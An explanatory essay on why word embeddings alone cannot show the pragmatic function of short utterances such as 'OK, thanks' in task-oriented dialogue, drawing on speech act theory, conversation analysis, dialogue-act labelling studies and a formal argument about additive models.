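# Why word meaning alone does not show what an utterance does in a dialogue

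## Word meaning, speech acts and user satisfaction: the background

Semantics is the study of what words and sentences mean by convention, and pragmatics is the study of what people do with them in particular situations. In ordinary talk, the conventional meaning of a sentence often doesn't show what the speaker is using it to do. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it's nice out today", which can be an invitation, a comparison with an earlier day or, if the weather is bad, an ironic remark. This is also a problem for software that converses with people, most plainly when replies are very short.

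Two invented chats both end with the user writing "OK, thanks", but only the first user gets a table. Both users ask a booking assistant for a table for four at an Italian restaurant on Friday at seven. In the first chat, the assistant books one and gives a reference number. In the second, it offers a table for two. When the user repeats that four people are coming, it offers four seats on Saturday. When the user repeats that it has to be Friday, the assistant replies that it can't find a restaurant called Friday. The user then writes "OK, thanks" and closes the window.

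The last messages of the booked chat and the failed chat are identical. In the booked chat the message closes a finished task, while in the failed chat the sender is giving up on one. Anyone can tell which chat is which by reading them from the start, but not from the last message alone.

### Meaning from the company words keep

Computer representations of word meaning are usually based on the observation that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put this forward in the 1950s. According to *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), they had noticed that synonyms like "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to occur near the same words ("eye", "examined"), and Harris held that the difference in meaning between two words roughly matches the difference in their environments. Firth's famous version, "You shall know a word by the company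 it keeps", is still quoted in lecture slides (Çöltekin, 2026).

The distributional hypothesis links a word's meaning to its distribution, the contexts where it occurs. In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) describes the link as causal, with similarity in meaning producing similarity in distribution. Researchers can therefore infer meaning from contexts. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. A reader who comes across descriptions of ongchoi sautéed with garlic, served over rice, and with its leaves in a salty sauce will guess that it is a leafy green, because the words "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts. Distributional semantics, the approach built on the hypothesis, automates this inference for a whole vocabulary.

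An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that an algorithm derives from the contexts in which a word occurs in a large collection of text. The numbers work as coordinates, so words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. In a set of embeddings that Boleda plots, "mayonnaise", "ketchup" and "mustard" are closer to one another than to "jam" or "syrup". A static embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, so "mouse" has one vector whether it means the animal or the computer device.

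A contextual embedding is a vector for one occurrence of a word, which a neural network computes from the word and the text around it. BERT is the most widely used network of this type. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that BERT is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, and so learns to use a word's neighbours when computing its vector. The two senses of *mouse* then get different vectors. Boleda judges that newer models of this sort have largely overcome the problem of having one vector for several meanings. She treats large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics, with something like static embeddings at the bottom layer.

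The name "contextual" can mislead, because the context is only the text that the network receives. If that text is just "OK, thanks", the only context for "OK" is "thanks", and the network computes the same vectors for the chat that ended in a booking and the one that failed. Adding the dialogue history, the turns before the utterance, makes the vectors differ, but only experiments can show whether the difference is useful. A words-only model, which receives the current utterance without the history, can use either type of embedding.

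Many dialogue systems also need an utterance vector, a single vector that represents a whole message. The simplest method is to add up the word vectors, and Boleda (2019), in *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, reports that this often beats more sophisticated methods on short phrases. Addition also disambiguates words a little. For example, adding "cost" to "cut" moves the result away from scissors and towards saving money. However, the phrase vector stays generic. It can reflect that "red box" generally means a box of that colour, but not that one speaker, on one occasion, meant a box with red things in it. Likewise, the sum of "OK" and "thanks" cannot reflect what a particular speaker meant by them on a particular occasion.

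### What a speaker does with the words

Philosophers described what utterances do before anyone computed word vectors. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin treated utterances as actions. A speech act is an act that a speaker performs with an utterance, such as a request, a promise, a warning or an apology. *Speech Acts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it more exactly as a type of act that a person can perform by meaning that they are performing it. Promising and asking fit this definition, but convincing does not, because a speaker can mean to convince somebody and fail.

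Austin used the term "illocutionary force" for what an utterance counts as. He argued that a hearer can understand every word and still not know the force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. John Searle, who developed the theory after Austin, analysed speech acts as having the form F(p), where F is the force and p is the content the speaker applies it to. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content but different forces. Grammar signals the force in these sentences but not in the remark about punctuality, where the hearer has to get it from somewhere else.

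L. J. Cohen objected in 1964 that the concept of force is redundant because meaning already accounts for it. On his view, anyone who utters "I promise to read that novel" has promised because of what the sentence means. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person talking in their sleep, who can utter the same sentence without promising anything. Force must therefore depend on further conditions as well as meaning, including that the speaker is serious. "OK, thanks" is also an awkward case for Cohen. "Thanks" is about as conventional a way to thank someone as English has, and arguably both users do thank the assistant, but that doesn't settle whether the user is accepting a result or giving up after a failure.

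Paul Grice added an account of how hearers get from a speaker's words to what the speaker means. He used the term "implicature" for what a speaker implies without stating it. In an example from *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), Ann asks "Do you sell paste?" and Bill answers "I sell rubber cement". Ann concludes that Bill does not sell paste, which she could not have learned from a dictionary entry for "rubber cement".

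Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, explain the reasoning behind an exchange in a recorded phone call. A travel agent asks a client what day in May the client wants to travel, and the client replies with the dates of a meeting, the 12th to the 15th. Taken literally, the reply does not answer the question. The agent assumes, by Grice's maxim of relevance, that the client has some reason to mention the meeting. The client has to be at the meeting, and people like to arrive the day before, so the agent infers that the flight should be on the 11th. This inference starts from the agent's own question, without which the client's sentence would only give the dates of a meeting.

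Pragmatic meaning is what a speaker does or conveys by an utterance in its situation, beyond what the words mean by convention. In *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, Westera and Boleda (2019) argue that we should not expect word vectors to capture it. They distinguish expression meaning, which stays constant across contexts, from speaker meaning, which belongs to one speaker on one occasion. For example, in the right setting, a speaker could use "The red cat is chasing a mouse" to describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. A static embedding pools all the uses of a word in a text collection, and they argue that expression meaning should be exactly this kind of pool, which serves as a common starting point for interpretation. In their view, reference and truth, which critics find missing from word vectors, belong to speaker meaning.

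They also show that the meaning of an expression is not the same as its most typical use. "Jack and Jill got married" typically conveys that they married each other, but a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction, so the typical reading cannot be what the sentence itself means. Similarly, perhaps most people who write "OK, thanks" to an assistant are content, and a system that always assumed so would often be right. But the assumption would rest only on how often users are content, and it would be wrong about those who had given up.

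Many researchers hold that distribution captures only part of meaning and try to combine word vectors with logical representations. Westera and Boleda argue against this view. The dispute makes little difference for the two chats, because on either view the vector for "OK" mixes contented uses with resigned ones, and something other than the vector is needed to distinguish them.

Computational researchers usually treat identifying an utterance's function as a labelling task. They label each utterance with a dialogue act, which names its function in the conversation, such as question, acceptance, rejection or acknowledgement. Unlike speech acts, dialogue acts also cover what Jurafsky and Martin call grounding, the signals by which people show each other that they have understood. Jurafsky and Martin compare these signals to a lift button that lights up when somebody presses it. A dialogue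 act can therefore record how an utterance responds to the previous turn. DAMSL, a general-purpose labelling scheme, has backward-looking tags for this, such as accept, reject or signal of understanding, and separate forward-looking tags, such as offer or thanking.

Dialogue acts also come from a closed list drawn up for a purpose. The Verbmobil-1 system for scheduling meetings had 18 high-level acts, including one for suggesting a date. A restaurant recommendation system called HIS had 11. In a sample HIS conversation, the user's last line, "Ok, thank you goodbye", is labelled only "bye", for closing the dialogue. Both "OK, thanks" messages would presumably get the same label, and it would be correct each time. DAMSL could distinguish them, since the "OK" in the booked chat could count as accepting what the assistant did and the "OK" in the failed chat as a bare acknowledgement. How much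 we can learn about pragmatic meaning from a labelling task thus depends on how fine the list's distinctions are.

### Sentiment, completion and satisfaction

The operator of a booking assistant may care less about the label than about whether the user left satisfied. *CAUSE* (2024) defines user satisfaction estimation as predicting how satisfied the user is with a dialogue. The prediction may concern one turn or the whole conversation. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), experts scored both individual turns and whole conversations, and their scores showed that satisfaction fluctuated as users interacted with the system. The paper's task is to predict the user's satisfaction and next action from the dialogue so far.

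Satisfaction is easy to confuse with the sentiment of a message. Sentiment is positive or negative evaluation in language, and some words carry it by themselves, such as "great" and "love" or "terrible" and "hate". It is a property of the wording, so "OK, thanks" is mildly positive in both the failed chat and the one that ended in a booking.

Task completion, by contrast, is a fact about the outcome. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, define the task success rate as the percentage of times the system booked the right flight or put the right event on the calendar, which can be checked against the user's goal without asking how anyone felt. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) reports success and sentiment separately for this reason. A simulated user has a goal, and the dialogue succeeds if the system gives the requested information,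 proposes something that fits the user's constraints and completes a booking where the goal calls for one. The sentiment score is an average over the turns, and according to the paper, a positive score does not guarantee success.

Separating task completion from user satisfaction takes more care, because one common definition nearly equates them. *DEUS* (2021) adopts, for digital assistants, Diane Kelly's definition of satisfaction as "the fulfillment of a specified desire or goal". If satisfaction were only that, a booking record would be enough to show that a user who wanted a booking was satisfied.

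Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, examined how much task completion explains user satisfaction. Five crowd workers rated each of 40 conversations in which one person, who was treated as the system, recommended films to another. Task completion, defined as the system making suggestions that the user finally accepts, correlated strongly with the overall rating, as did the system's attempt to interest the user in something unfamiliar. Both had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Task completion alone accounted for about 69% of the variation in overall ratings. The figure rose to about 83% when the analysis also included the attempt to interest the user, the system's understanding of the request and its efficiency.

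On these numbers, task completion explains much of the overall impression but leaves a sizeable part unexplained. That part may well be larger than measured, because the same workers rated completion and overall impression for the same conversation, which tends to pull the two scores together, and because they were onlookers who were not looking for a film themselves. In the restaurant case, a user could get the table but be annoyed at having to make five corrections. Another could leave without a booking but quite content, having learned at once that every restaurant was full on Friday and been offered a sensible alternative.

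The last line of the failed chat is politely worded, but the task is incomplete and the user is very likely dissatisfied, though only the user could confirm it. A words-only model can detect only the politeness. Many messages are easier than this one. A user who writes "that's the wrong restaurant again" expresses the complaint and some of the history in the words themselves. How often the words are enough has to be measured, which raises two questions. What does a system lose when it represents only the words of an utterance? How much of that loss do models recover by reading the earlier turns?

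## How earlier turns decide what a short phrase does

A words-only model loses whatever part of an utterance's function comes from its place in the conversation. In an example from Bangerter and Clark's *Navigating joint projects with dialogue* (2003), Anna asks "Where's the skillet?" and Benoit answers "In the pantry". He could use the same three words to finish a sentence about where he found the cat. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), an early work of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded everyday talk), Schegloff and Sacks argued that no feature of an utterance's sound, grammar, meaning or logic is enough to tell an answer from a plain statement. Hearers have to go by where the utterance comes in the conversation, for instance straight after a question.

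### The slot that the last turn opens

A question and its answer form an adjacency pair, as do two greetings, or an offer and its acceptance. In such a pair, two speakers each produce one utterance, one right after the other, and the first calls for a second of a matching type. Schegloff and Sacks give the basic rule that a speaker who has produced a recognisable first part should stop, and the other person should supply the matching second part. Listeners then understand whatever comes next in relation to the first part. A bare "yes" accepts a drink after "Would you like some tea?" and gives information after "Is this the train to Geneva?"

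A phrase's place in the dialogue can also narrow what it conveys. In *Distributional Semantics in Use*, Bernardi, Boleda and colleagues (2015) give the example of answering "Did you eat all the cookies?" with "I ate some", which conveys that some cookies are left. But when a host warns that eating "some of the cookies" would leave too few for the party, "some" also covers eating all of them.

Even the difference between accepting and rejecting can depend entirely on the previous turn. Bernardi and colleagues quote two exchanges from a 2014 paper by Schlöder and Fernández in which the reply is "Yes it is". In one, the first speaker says "it's an original idea". In the other, the first speaker remarks that the shape of a banana is "not really handy". The reply accepts the remark about the idea but rejects the one about the banana.

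This works because "Yes it is" is incomplete, and the hearer completes it from the previous turn, as "it is an original idea" or "it is handy". Both completed sentences are positive, so one agrees with a positive statement and the other contradicts a negative one. The previous turn alone can determine whether the reply agrees or contradicts, with no change to the reply itself.

Walker (1996) showed in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* that contradicting a statement is enough to signal rejection, but that a reply can be consistent with a statement without accepting it. "OK", for example, contradicts almost nothing, so its consistency with the previous turn is very weak evidence that the speaker has accepted anything. Hearers therefore also use prosody (the melody, loudness and timing of speech) and information structure (roughly, how a sentence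 divides known information from new).

### Showing understanding and moving on

A reply also shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. Schegloff and Sacks use this to explain why greetings and farewells come in pairs when one utterance might seem enough. The second utterance shows the first speaker whether the other person understood and is willing to go along. It can also reveal a misunderstanding that the other person hasn't noticed.

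Dialogue acts can record this grounding. For Bangerter and Clark, its aim is a mutual belief that the addressee has understood "well enough for current purposes". If Benoit says "uh-huh" while Anna is still talking, he signals that she can continue. If he asks "Where's the what?", he shows which word he missed. His answer "In the pantry" also provides some grounding, since he could hardly have given it without understanding the question.

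Bangerter and Clark argue that people also use small words of this type to guide each other through a task they are doing together. Suppose Ed has asked John to help move two benches. Ed says "Okay, let's move this bench first", and John says "Okay". Ed's "okay" opens a smaller task within the larger one, and John's "okay" commits him to it. Bangerter and Clark propose that people use "okay" and "all right" mainly to enter and leave such joint tasks, and "uh-huh", "m-hm" and "yeah" to carry on within them. They examined this proposal in recordings of people whose goals they knew, such as one person directing another in building a Lego model.

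One example comes from a phone call about American football. A caller mentions liking a player, and the other person asks which team he plays for. The caller answers "Miami", the other person says "Okay", and the caller moves on to another player. The "okay" closes a side question asked two turns earlier. A task such as moving two benches can stay open for much longer, so a system that reads only the previous turn may fail to identify what an "okay" closes.

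Ending a whole conversation is harder than ending a side question. Whenever someone finishes a turn, the other person can speak, so taking turns does not by itself end the conversation. A person who just falls silent will seem angry or brusque. Exchanging goodbyes partly solves this, but a sudden "goodbye" could cut off something the other person still wanted to mention.

Schegloff and Sacks found that speakers often begin to close a conversation with what they call a possible pre-closing, such as "O.K." or "We-ell" said with falling pitch as a whole turn. The speaker passes up the chance to say more and gives the other person a free turn. That person can bring up something new, or can answer with another "O.K.", after which both move towards goodbye. The conversation may also continue long after a possible pre-closing. In one 85-page transcript, the first is on page 20.

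"O.K." works as an offer to close the conversation only when the participants can recognise that a topic has ended. In the middle of a topic, it does something else. Schegloff and Sacks also list "ok" and "thank you" among the words that can make up the final exchange, but point out that these words have other uses and so do not mark an ending by themselves.

"OK, thanks" at the end of a chat with a booking assistant is recognisable as a closing whether or not a booking was made. The earlier turns show whether the user's request was still open at that point. The assistant's last message is often enough to establish this. But if that message was "Is there anything else I can help you with?", it could have followed a success or a failure, and the evidence is in the turns before it.

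### Counting the uses of "okay" and "yeah"

These examples show that function can depend on position, but not how often the problem comes up. *Affirmative Cue Words in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Gravano, Hirschberg and Beňuš, 2012) counts the functions of "okay", "yeah" and similar words in about nine hours of recorded English. In each of the 12 conversations, two people separated by a curtain played computer games in which they had to identify and move images together. These words made up 7.8% of everything the speakers said.

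Three people labelled all 5,456 of these words using the transcript and the sound, choosing from ten functions. Agreement means the speaker believes or agrees with what the other person said. A backchannel means only "I hear you, please continue". Other labels cover words that begin or end a segment of the conversation, sometimes while also agreeing. For three words, the table shows what share of uses had each function.

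| Function | "okay" (2,265 uses) | "yeah" (903 uses) | "mm-hm" (478 uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 48% | 83% | 12% |
| Backchannel | 5% | 8% | 83% |
| Beginning a new segment | 24% | under 1% | 0% |
| Agreeing and ending a segment | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Agreeing and beginning a segment | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Other functions | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| No majority label | 7% | 6% | 3% |

In these games, the word alone is thus a fairly good guide to function for "yeah" and "mm-hm", but a poor one for "okay". Someone who took every "okay" as agreement would be wrong about half the time, mostly because speakers often used it to start something new.

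"Yeah" is much less predictable in casual talk. Jurafsky, Shriberg and colleagues (1998), in *Lexical, Prosodic, and Syntactic Cues for Dialog Acts*, used 1,155 telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, in which seven linguistics students had labelled about 205,000 utterances. They compared four acts that people often perform with the same few words: a continuer, which is close to what Gravano and his co-authors call a backchannel; agreement; an affirmative answer to a yes-no question; and "incipient speakership", where the person acknowledges what the other has said and then starts talking.

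People used "yeah" on its own for these four acts 16,634 times. About 42% of the uses were continuers, 29% came from people who went on to speak, 20% were agreements and 10% were answers. "Uh-huh" was more specialised, and 84% of its uses were continuers. "Okay" was the most frequent affirmative word in the games, but people used it for these acts only 611 times on the phone. This fits Bangerter and Clark's proposal, since people chatting on the phone have fewer joint tasks to enter and leave than people playing a game.

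Jurafsky and colleagues nevertheless concluded that words are the strongest cue to which act a speaker is performing. Among the four acts, "exactly" and "that's right" occurred only as agreements. Most of the difficulty in identifying the act comes from a few very common words.

What a short phrase does can also depend on what comes after it. To recognise "yeah" as an answer, a system has to know that somebody asked a question. But Jurafsky and colleagues assigned the label of incipient speakership by checking whether the same person kept talking. A system that has to interpret each "yeah" as it arrives can only predict whether the speaker will continue, however much of the earlier dialogue it has read.

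### What listeners gain from context

*On the role of context and prosody in the interpretation of 'okay'* (Gravano, Benus and colleagues, 2007) tests whether people need the surrounding talk to interpret "okay" or whether the sound of the word is enough. Twenty listeners heard 54 recordings of "okay" from the same games, first cut out of the conversation and then within the speaker's whole turn, together with the other player's preceding turn. Each time, they chose between agreement, backchannel and the start of a new topic.

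The researchers measured agreement among the listeners with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.12 for the isolated words and 0.29 with context. The listeners therefore agreed little about what an "okay" was doing when they heard only the word, and somewhat more when they heard the talk around it. Listeners can agree and still be wrong, but it is hard to see how they could have been accurate while agreeing so little.

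Context helped most with "okay" at the start of a new topic, where kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.50. Kappa rose from 0.09 to 0.23 for "okay" as agreement, and only from 0.12 to 0.16 for "okay" as a backchannel. Some of this improvement cannot come from earlier turns, because the recordings with context also included what the speaker said after "okay", and a speaker who begins a new topic necessarily continues. The number of words after "okay" was one of the features associated with listeners choosing the new-topic label. The experiment therefore shows the value of surrounding talk in general, and probably overstates what the earlier turn contributes.

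In another respect, the figures understate how useful context ordinarily is, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that had divided their original labellers. When all three labellers had agreed on an "okay", context raised the listeners' kappa from 0.16 to 0.45. When no two had agreed, kappa rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, so some uses of "okay" seem to stay ambiguous even for people who can hear the conversation.

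Labels that separate hearing from agreeing are particularly unstable. In the 2007 paper, Gravano and colleagues counted 286 backchannel uses of "okay" in one part of the games recordings, but the 2012 paper reports only 120 for the whole collection. The labelling must have changed in between, so the shares of agreement and backchannel in the table are less reliable than they look. The distinction matters because a user who says "okay" to a proposed booking may be accepting it or just following along.

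### Different words for the same job

Different wordings can also do the same job. Eshghi, Shalyminov and Lemon (2017), in *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data*, call dialogues pragmatically synonymous when they lead to the same result for the purpose at hand. In their shopping examples, one customer says "I would like an LG laptop sorry uhm phone". Another says "a phone" in reply to one question and "LG" in reply to the next. A third answers a question about a computer with "no, a phone" and then gives the brand. All three dialogues give the system the same information, that the customer wants an LG phone.

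The customers in these examples differ mainly in how they spread the content over turns and corrections, which Eshghi and colleagues call interactional variation. Speakers also show lexical variation, choosing different words whose meanings are close enough for the task. Expressions that are equivalent in one task are often not equivalent in another. "A table for four" and "there'll be four of us" amount to the same request at a restaurant, but not in a furniture shop. One way to find such equivalences is to group expressions by the actions they lead to, such as a flight booking or a database query.

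Eshghi and colleagues tested how well software handles interactional variation. They added hesitations, restarts and corrections, such as "with french oh no spanish food", to artificial restaurant-search dialogues but left the final request recoverable. A neural network that other researchers had trained to a perfect score on the original type of dialogue did very badly at working out the database query from the altered ones. A system with a hand-built or learned grammar, which assembles the meaning word by word across turns, could process 65% of the altered dialogues after training on only five of the originals. The neural network's results show that software can score perfectly on one way of making a request and fail on another that people would treat as the same. The network had trained on clean dialogues, so the results don't rule out that it could learn to handle corrections.

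Users who give up may write "OK, thanks", "never mind" or "I'll just ring them". A system that estimates satisfaction has to group these messages together, but separate the resigned "OK, thanks" from the contented one. If it relied on similarity between the words, it would get both wrong.

### What the earlier turns leave out

A full transcript still lacks the sound of the voice. Hockey (1992), in *Prosody and the interpretation of cue phrases*, found that recurring pitch patterns in words such as "okay" and "uh-huh" went with differences in turn-taking. In the game recordings that Gravano and colleagues labelled, more than 60% of the backchannel uses of "okay", "yeah", "mm-hm" and "uh-huh" ended with rising pitch. Speakers who used "okay" or "yeah" to agree mostly let the pitch fall or kept it level. An "okay" or "yeah" that agreed and ended a segment was also quieter than other uses of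 the word. However, "mm-hm" usually rose even when the speaker was agreeing, so rising pitch does not always distinguish a backchannel from agreement.

In the 2007 experiment, Gravano and colleagues found that most of the links between a word's sound and the listeners' choices disappeared once the listeners could hear the surrounding turns. The notable exception was that listeners still associated a rise in pitch at the end of the word with "go on" and a fall with the start of a new topic.

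How much a transcript loses overall is less clear. For Jurafsky and colleagues, one of the students who had labelled the Switchboard calls from text relabelled 44 of them while listening to the recordings. She changed only 114 of 5,757 labels, or 2%. This probably understates the loss, because she could see her old labels as she worked. The most common change, made 43 times, was from continuer to agreement, again at the boundary between hearing and agreeing. Pauses mattered as well as pitch. A "yeah" could sound like agreement if it ran straight into the speaker's next sentence, but like a mere continuer if a long silence separated the two. Shriberg, Stolcke and colleagues (1998), in *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?*, found that software also labelled utterances better when it had prosody as well as words. People typing to an assistant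 can't give these cues, except through substitutes like punctuation.

A transcript also leaves out some of what the speakers know. Fried and colleagues list social norms, shared goals, common knowledge and the visible surroundings as types of context alongside the conversation itself. In the full version of the "red box" story from the background section, which Bernardi and colleagues retell, Adrian and Barbara are sorting objects by colour into identical brown boxes. Adrian puts red socks in with the blue things, and Barbara tells him that they belong in "the red box". He understands her because he can see the boxes' contents, even if nobody has mentioned them.

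Shared knowledge can also come from talk that the record leaves out. In experiments by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs of people repeatedly identified abstract figures. A pair might start by describing one figure as looking like an angel and end up calling it "angel". Anyone who joined late would hear only the short name. An assistant that can see only today's chat is in a similar position if the user is still annoyed about last week's chat.

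Politeness can also make people say things whether or not they mean them. Schegloff and Sacks observe that saying goodbye without leaving room for a reply comes across as angry or brusque. Someone who has given up on a request might therefore say "thanks" to avoid seeming rude, even if they are not satisfied. There seems to be little published evidence on how often people thank a service that has just failed them, and habits from phone calls may not carry over to software. Reading an entire failed booking chat would show that the user left without a table, but not whether the thanks was sarcastic, automatic or a sincere response to the attempt.

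## What a vector built from words alone leaves out

An utterance vector is usually built from only the words of the utterance and statistics about how other people have used them. It contains far less than a transcript, even one that lacks tone of voice and shared knowledge. A better method can preserve some of what this one discards, such as word order, but not information the words never contained.

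### From counts to an utterance vector

In the simplest method Jurafsky and Martin describe for building word vectors, a program goes through a large text collection and counts the four words on either side of each occurrence of a word. In Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. A word's vector is its row of counts, with one number for every word in the vocabulary. Most of the numbers are zero.

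Programs usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to almost everything because their counts are large. Counts are never negative, so the cosine runs from 0, for words that share no neighbours, to 1, for words with the same neighbours in the same proportions. Using only the context words "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "information" and "digital", and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

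Raw counts give too much influence to words like "the", which occur near everything. A common remedy is tf-idf weighting, which multiplies each count by a factor that is smaller for less distinctive context words. In its basic form, the factor is the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of word vectors and n is the number of those vectors in which the context word has a nonzero count. The factor for a context word that occurs near every word is therefore log 1, which is zero.

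Milajevs and Purver (2014), in *Investigating the Contribution of Distributional Semantic Information for Dialogue Act Classification*, applied these steps to telephone conversations. They took their counts from five-word sequences in Google's collection of digitised books, treating the middle word as the target and the other four as its context. They used 3,000 context words, the most frequent in the collection after the top 100. To represent an utterance, they added its word vectors together or multiplied them number by number. Neither operation needs a grammar of complete sentences, which would work poorly on telephone speech.

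The table shows the addition for "OK, thanks", with invented weights and only three context words.

| | "confirmed" | "sorry" | "welcome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "thanks" | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| "OK, thanks" | 7 | 5 | 7 |

If the vector for "alright, cheers" were (5, 4, 6) and the vector for "wrong again" were (2, 9, 0), their cosines with "OK, thanks" would be 0.997 and 0.58, respectively. The vectors would correctly group the two ways of thanking somebody and separate them from the complaint. But the vector for "OK, thanks" also has sizeable values for both "confirmed" and "sorry", because people say "OK" after both good and bad news, so it doesn't show which kind of news this user had just received.

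### Word order and identical messages

Adding or multiplying word vectors gives the same result in any order. Milajevs and Purver give the example of "John, are there cookies" and "John, there are cookies". The first is a question or a request and the second is a statement, but they contain the same words and so get the same vector. One fix is to count pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, since only the question contains "are there" and only the statement contains "there are".

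Longer utterances are also harder to represent in a vector. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, points out that the number of sentences with distinct meanings grows exponentially with sentence length, while the number of dimensions stays fixed. The vectors must therefore become very large in magnitude, lie ever closer together or omit some detail. Emerson concludes that a sentence vector is in practice a lossy compression of the sentence.

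None of this explains the difficulty with "OK, thanks", which has two words in an unremarkable order. A perfect record of the message would be no more help than the sum, because a words-only model computes its output from the words and nothing else. If w is the message and f is the model, then f(w) is a single value, whether the message followed a booking or a string of failures. This is equally true of a sum of static embeddings, of BERT when it receives only the last message, and of a much larger network. A model that answers partly at random may give different answers on different occasions, but its probability of giving each answer is the same for both chats. (A language model that receives the earlier turns is not a words-only model, so this argument does not apply to it.)

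In one of Milajevs and Purver's test conversations, each speaker opens the call with "Okay", and the human labellers gave the two utterances different tags. The system, which added up each utterance's word vectors and ignored the previous turn, tagged both as acknowledgements and was wrong both times. Better vectors might have got one of them right, but a model that uses only the words would give both utterances the same tag, so it could not get both right.

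A few lines later, one speaker says "yes" twice in a row. The labellers marked both as agreement, but the system marked the first as agreement and the second as acknowledgement. The transcript capitalises only the first "Yes", so the system may have treated them as different words. Small differences like this can lead a words-only model to give different labels to what a reader would regard as the same message. Some may be informative, since "OK. Thanks." can look colder than "ok thanks!", but a capital letter in a transcript of speech is probably not informative.

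### A hundred identical messages

The dialogue history could add a lot of information that the words leave out. Suppose 100 chats with a booking assistant end with exactly "OK, thanks", and the user has completed the task in 60 of them but is giving up in the other 40.

A words-only model has to treat all 100 messages alike. If it predicts completion with probability p, it is right on average 60p + 40(1 − p) times, or 40 + 20p. This is highest when p is 1, which gives 60 correct predictions, so no words-only model can average more than 60% accuracy on these messages.

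Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome remains. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. For a 60–40 split it is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

With the message alone, the model's prediction is therefore almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Now suppose the model's input also includes whether the assistant had just answered successfully or had failed repeatedly.

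| What came before "OK, thanks" | Completion | Giving up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful answer | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Repeated failure | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| All chats | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The best strategy is to predict completion after a success and abandonment after repeated failure, which is right 55 + 35 = 90 times. The remaining entropy is about 0.41 bits in the chats with a successful answer and 0.54 bits in the others. The average, weighted by the number of chats, is 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the history removes about half a bit of uncertainty.

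The ten remaining errors come from describing the history so crudely. Five users gave up after an answer that counted as successful, perhaps because the assistant had booked the wrong branch of the restaurant. Five others finished despite repeated failures, perhaps because they had found its phone number and decided to phone the restaurant. A model that read the turns themselves might identify some of these users, but for others the chat might contain no sign of what happened.

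Accuracy and entropy do not always improve together. Suppose the history split the chats into one group where 20 users completed the task and 5 gave up, and another where 40 completed it and 35 gave up. Completion would be the better guess in both groups, so accuracy would stay at 60%, but entropy would fall slightly, to 0.93 bits. The history would still help a company that wanted to follow up the more doubtful chats, but a table of accuracies would not show this benefit.

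A small improvement in average accuracy can also hide a very large gain on the few messages that need the history. Suppose these 100 chats are part of a set of 1,000, and the words are enough to classify the other 900 correctly. Reading the history would then raise overall accuracy from 96% to 99%. Real data is needed to find out how common such messages are and how informative their histories are.

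### Why adding a score for the history is not enough

In the invented chats, a model could ignore the words and use the history alone, because the words are always the same. Usually both vary. A simple design would give the words one score and the history another, and decide by the total. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of this form additive. They study systems that combine text with images, but the algebra carries over to words w and history h:

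f(w, h) = a(w) + b(h)

A linear classifier trained on a word vector and a history vector joined end to end is additive too. It multiplies each number in the joined vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the total splits into a part from the words and a part from the history. A model can therefore receive the whole history and still be unable to use it to reinterpret the words.

The reply "Yes it is" shows where this fails, because it can accept one claim and reject another. Suppose "Yes it is" has score y and "No it isn't" has score n, while a history that ends in a positive claim has score p and one that ends in a negative claim has score q. Suppose also that the reply's score is added to the history's score, with a total above zero meaning acceptance and a total below zero meaning rejection.

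| Previous claim | Reply | Function | What the scores must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's an original idea" | "Yes it is" | Acceptance | p + y > 0 |
| "It's not really handy" | "No it isn't" | Acceptance | q + n > 0 |
| "It's an original idea" | "No it isn't" | Rejection | p + n < 0 |
| "It's not really handy" | "Yes it is" | Rejection | q + y < 0 |

Adding the two acceptance conditions gives p + q + y + n > 0, but adding the two rejection conditions gives p + q + y + n < 0. Both cannot be true, so no set of scores satisfies all four conditions. Replacing the zero threshold with another value t does not help, because the sum would then have to be both above and below 2t.

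The proof holds even if each score is the output of a large neural network, as long as the last step only adds the scores. An additive model can get any three of the four cases right, but not all four.

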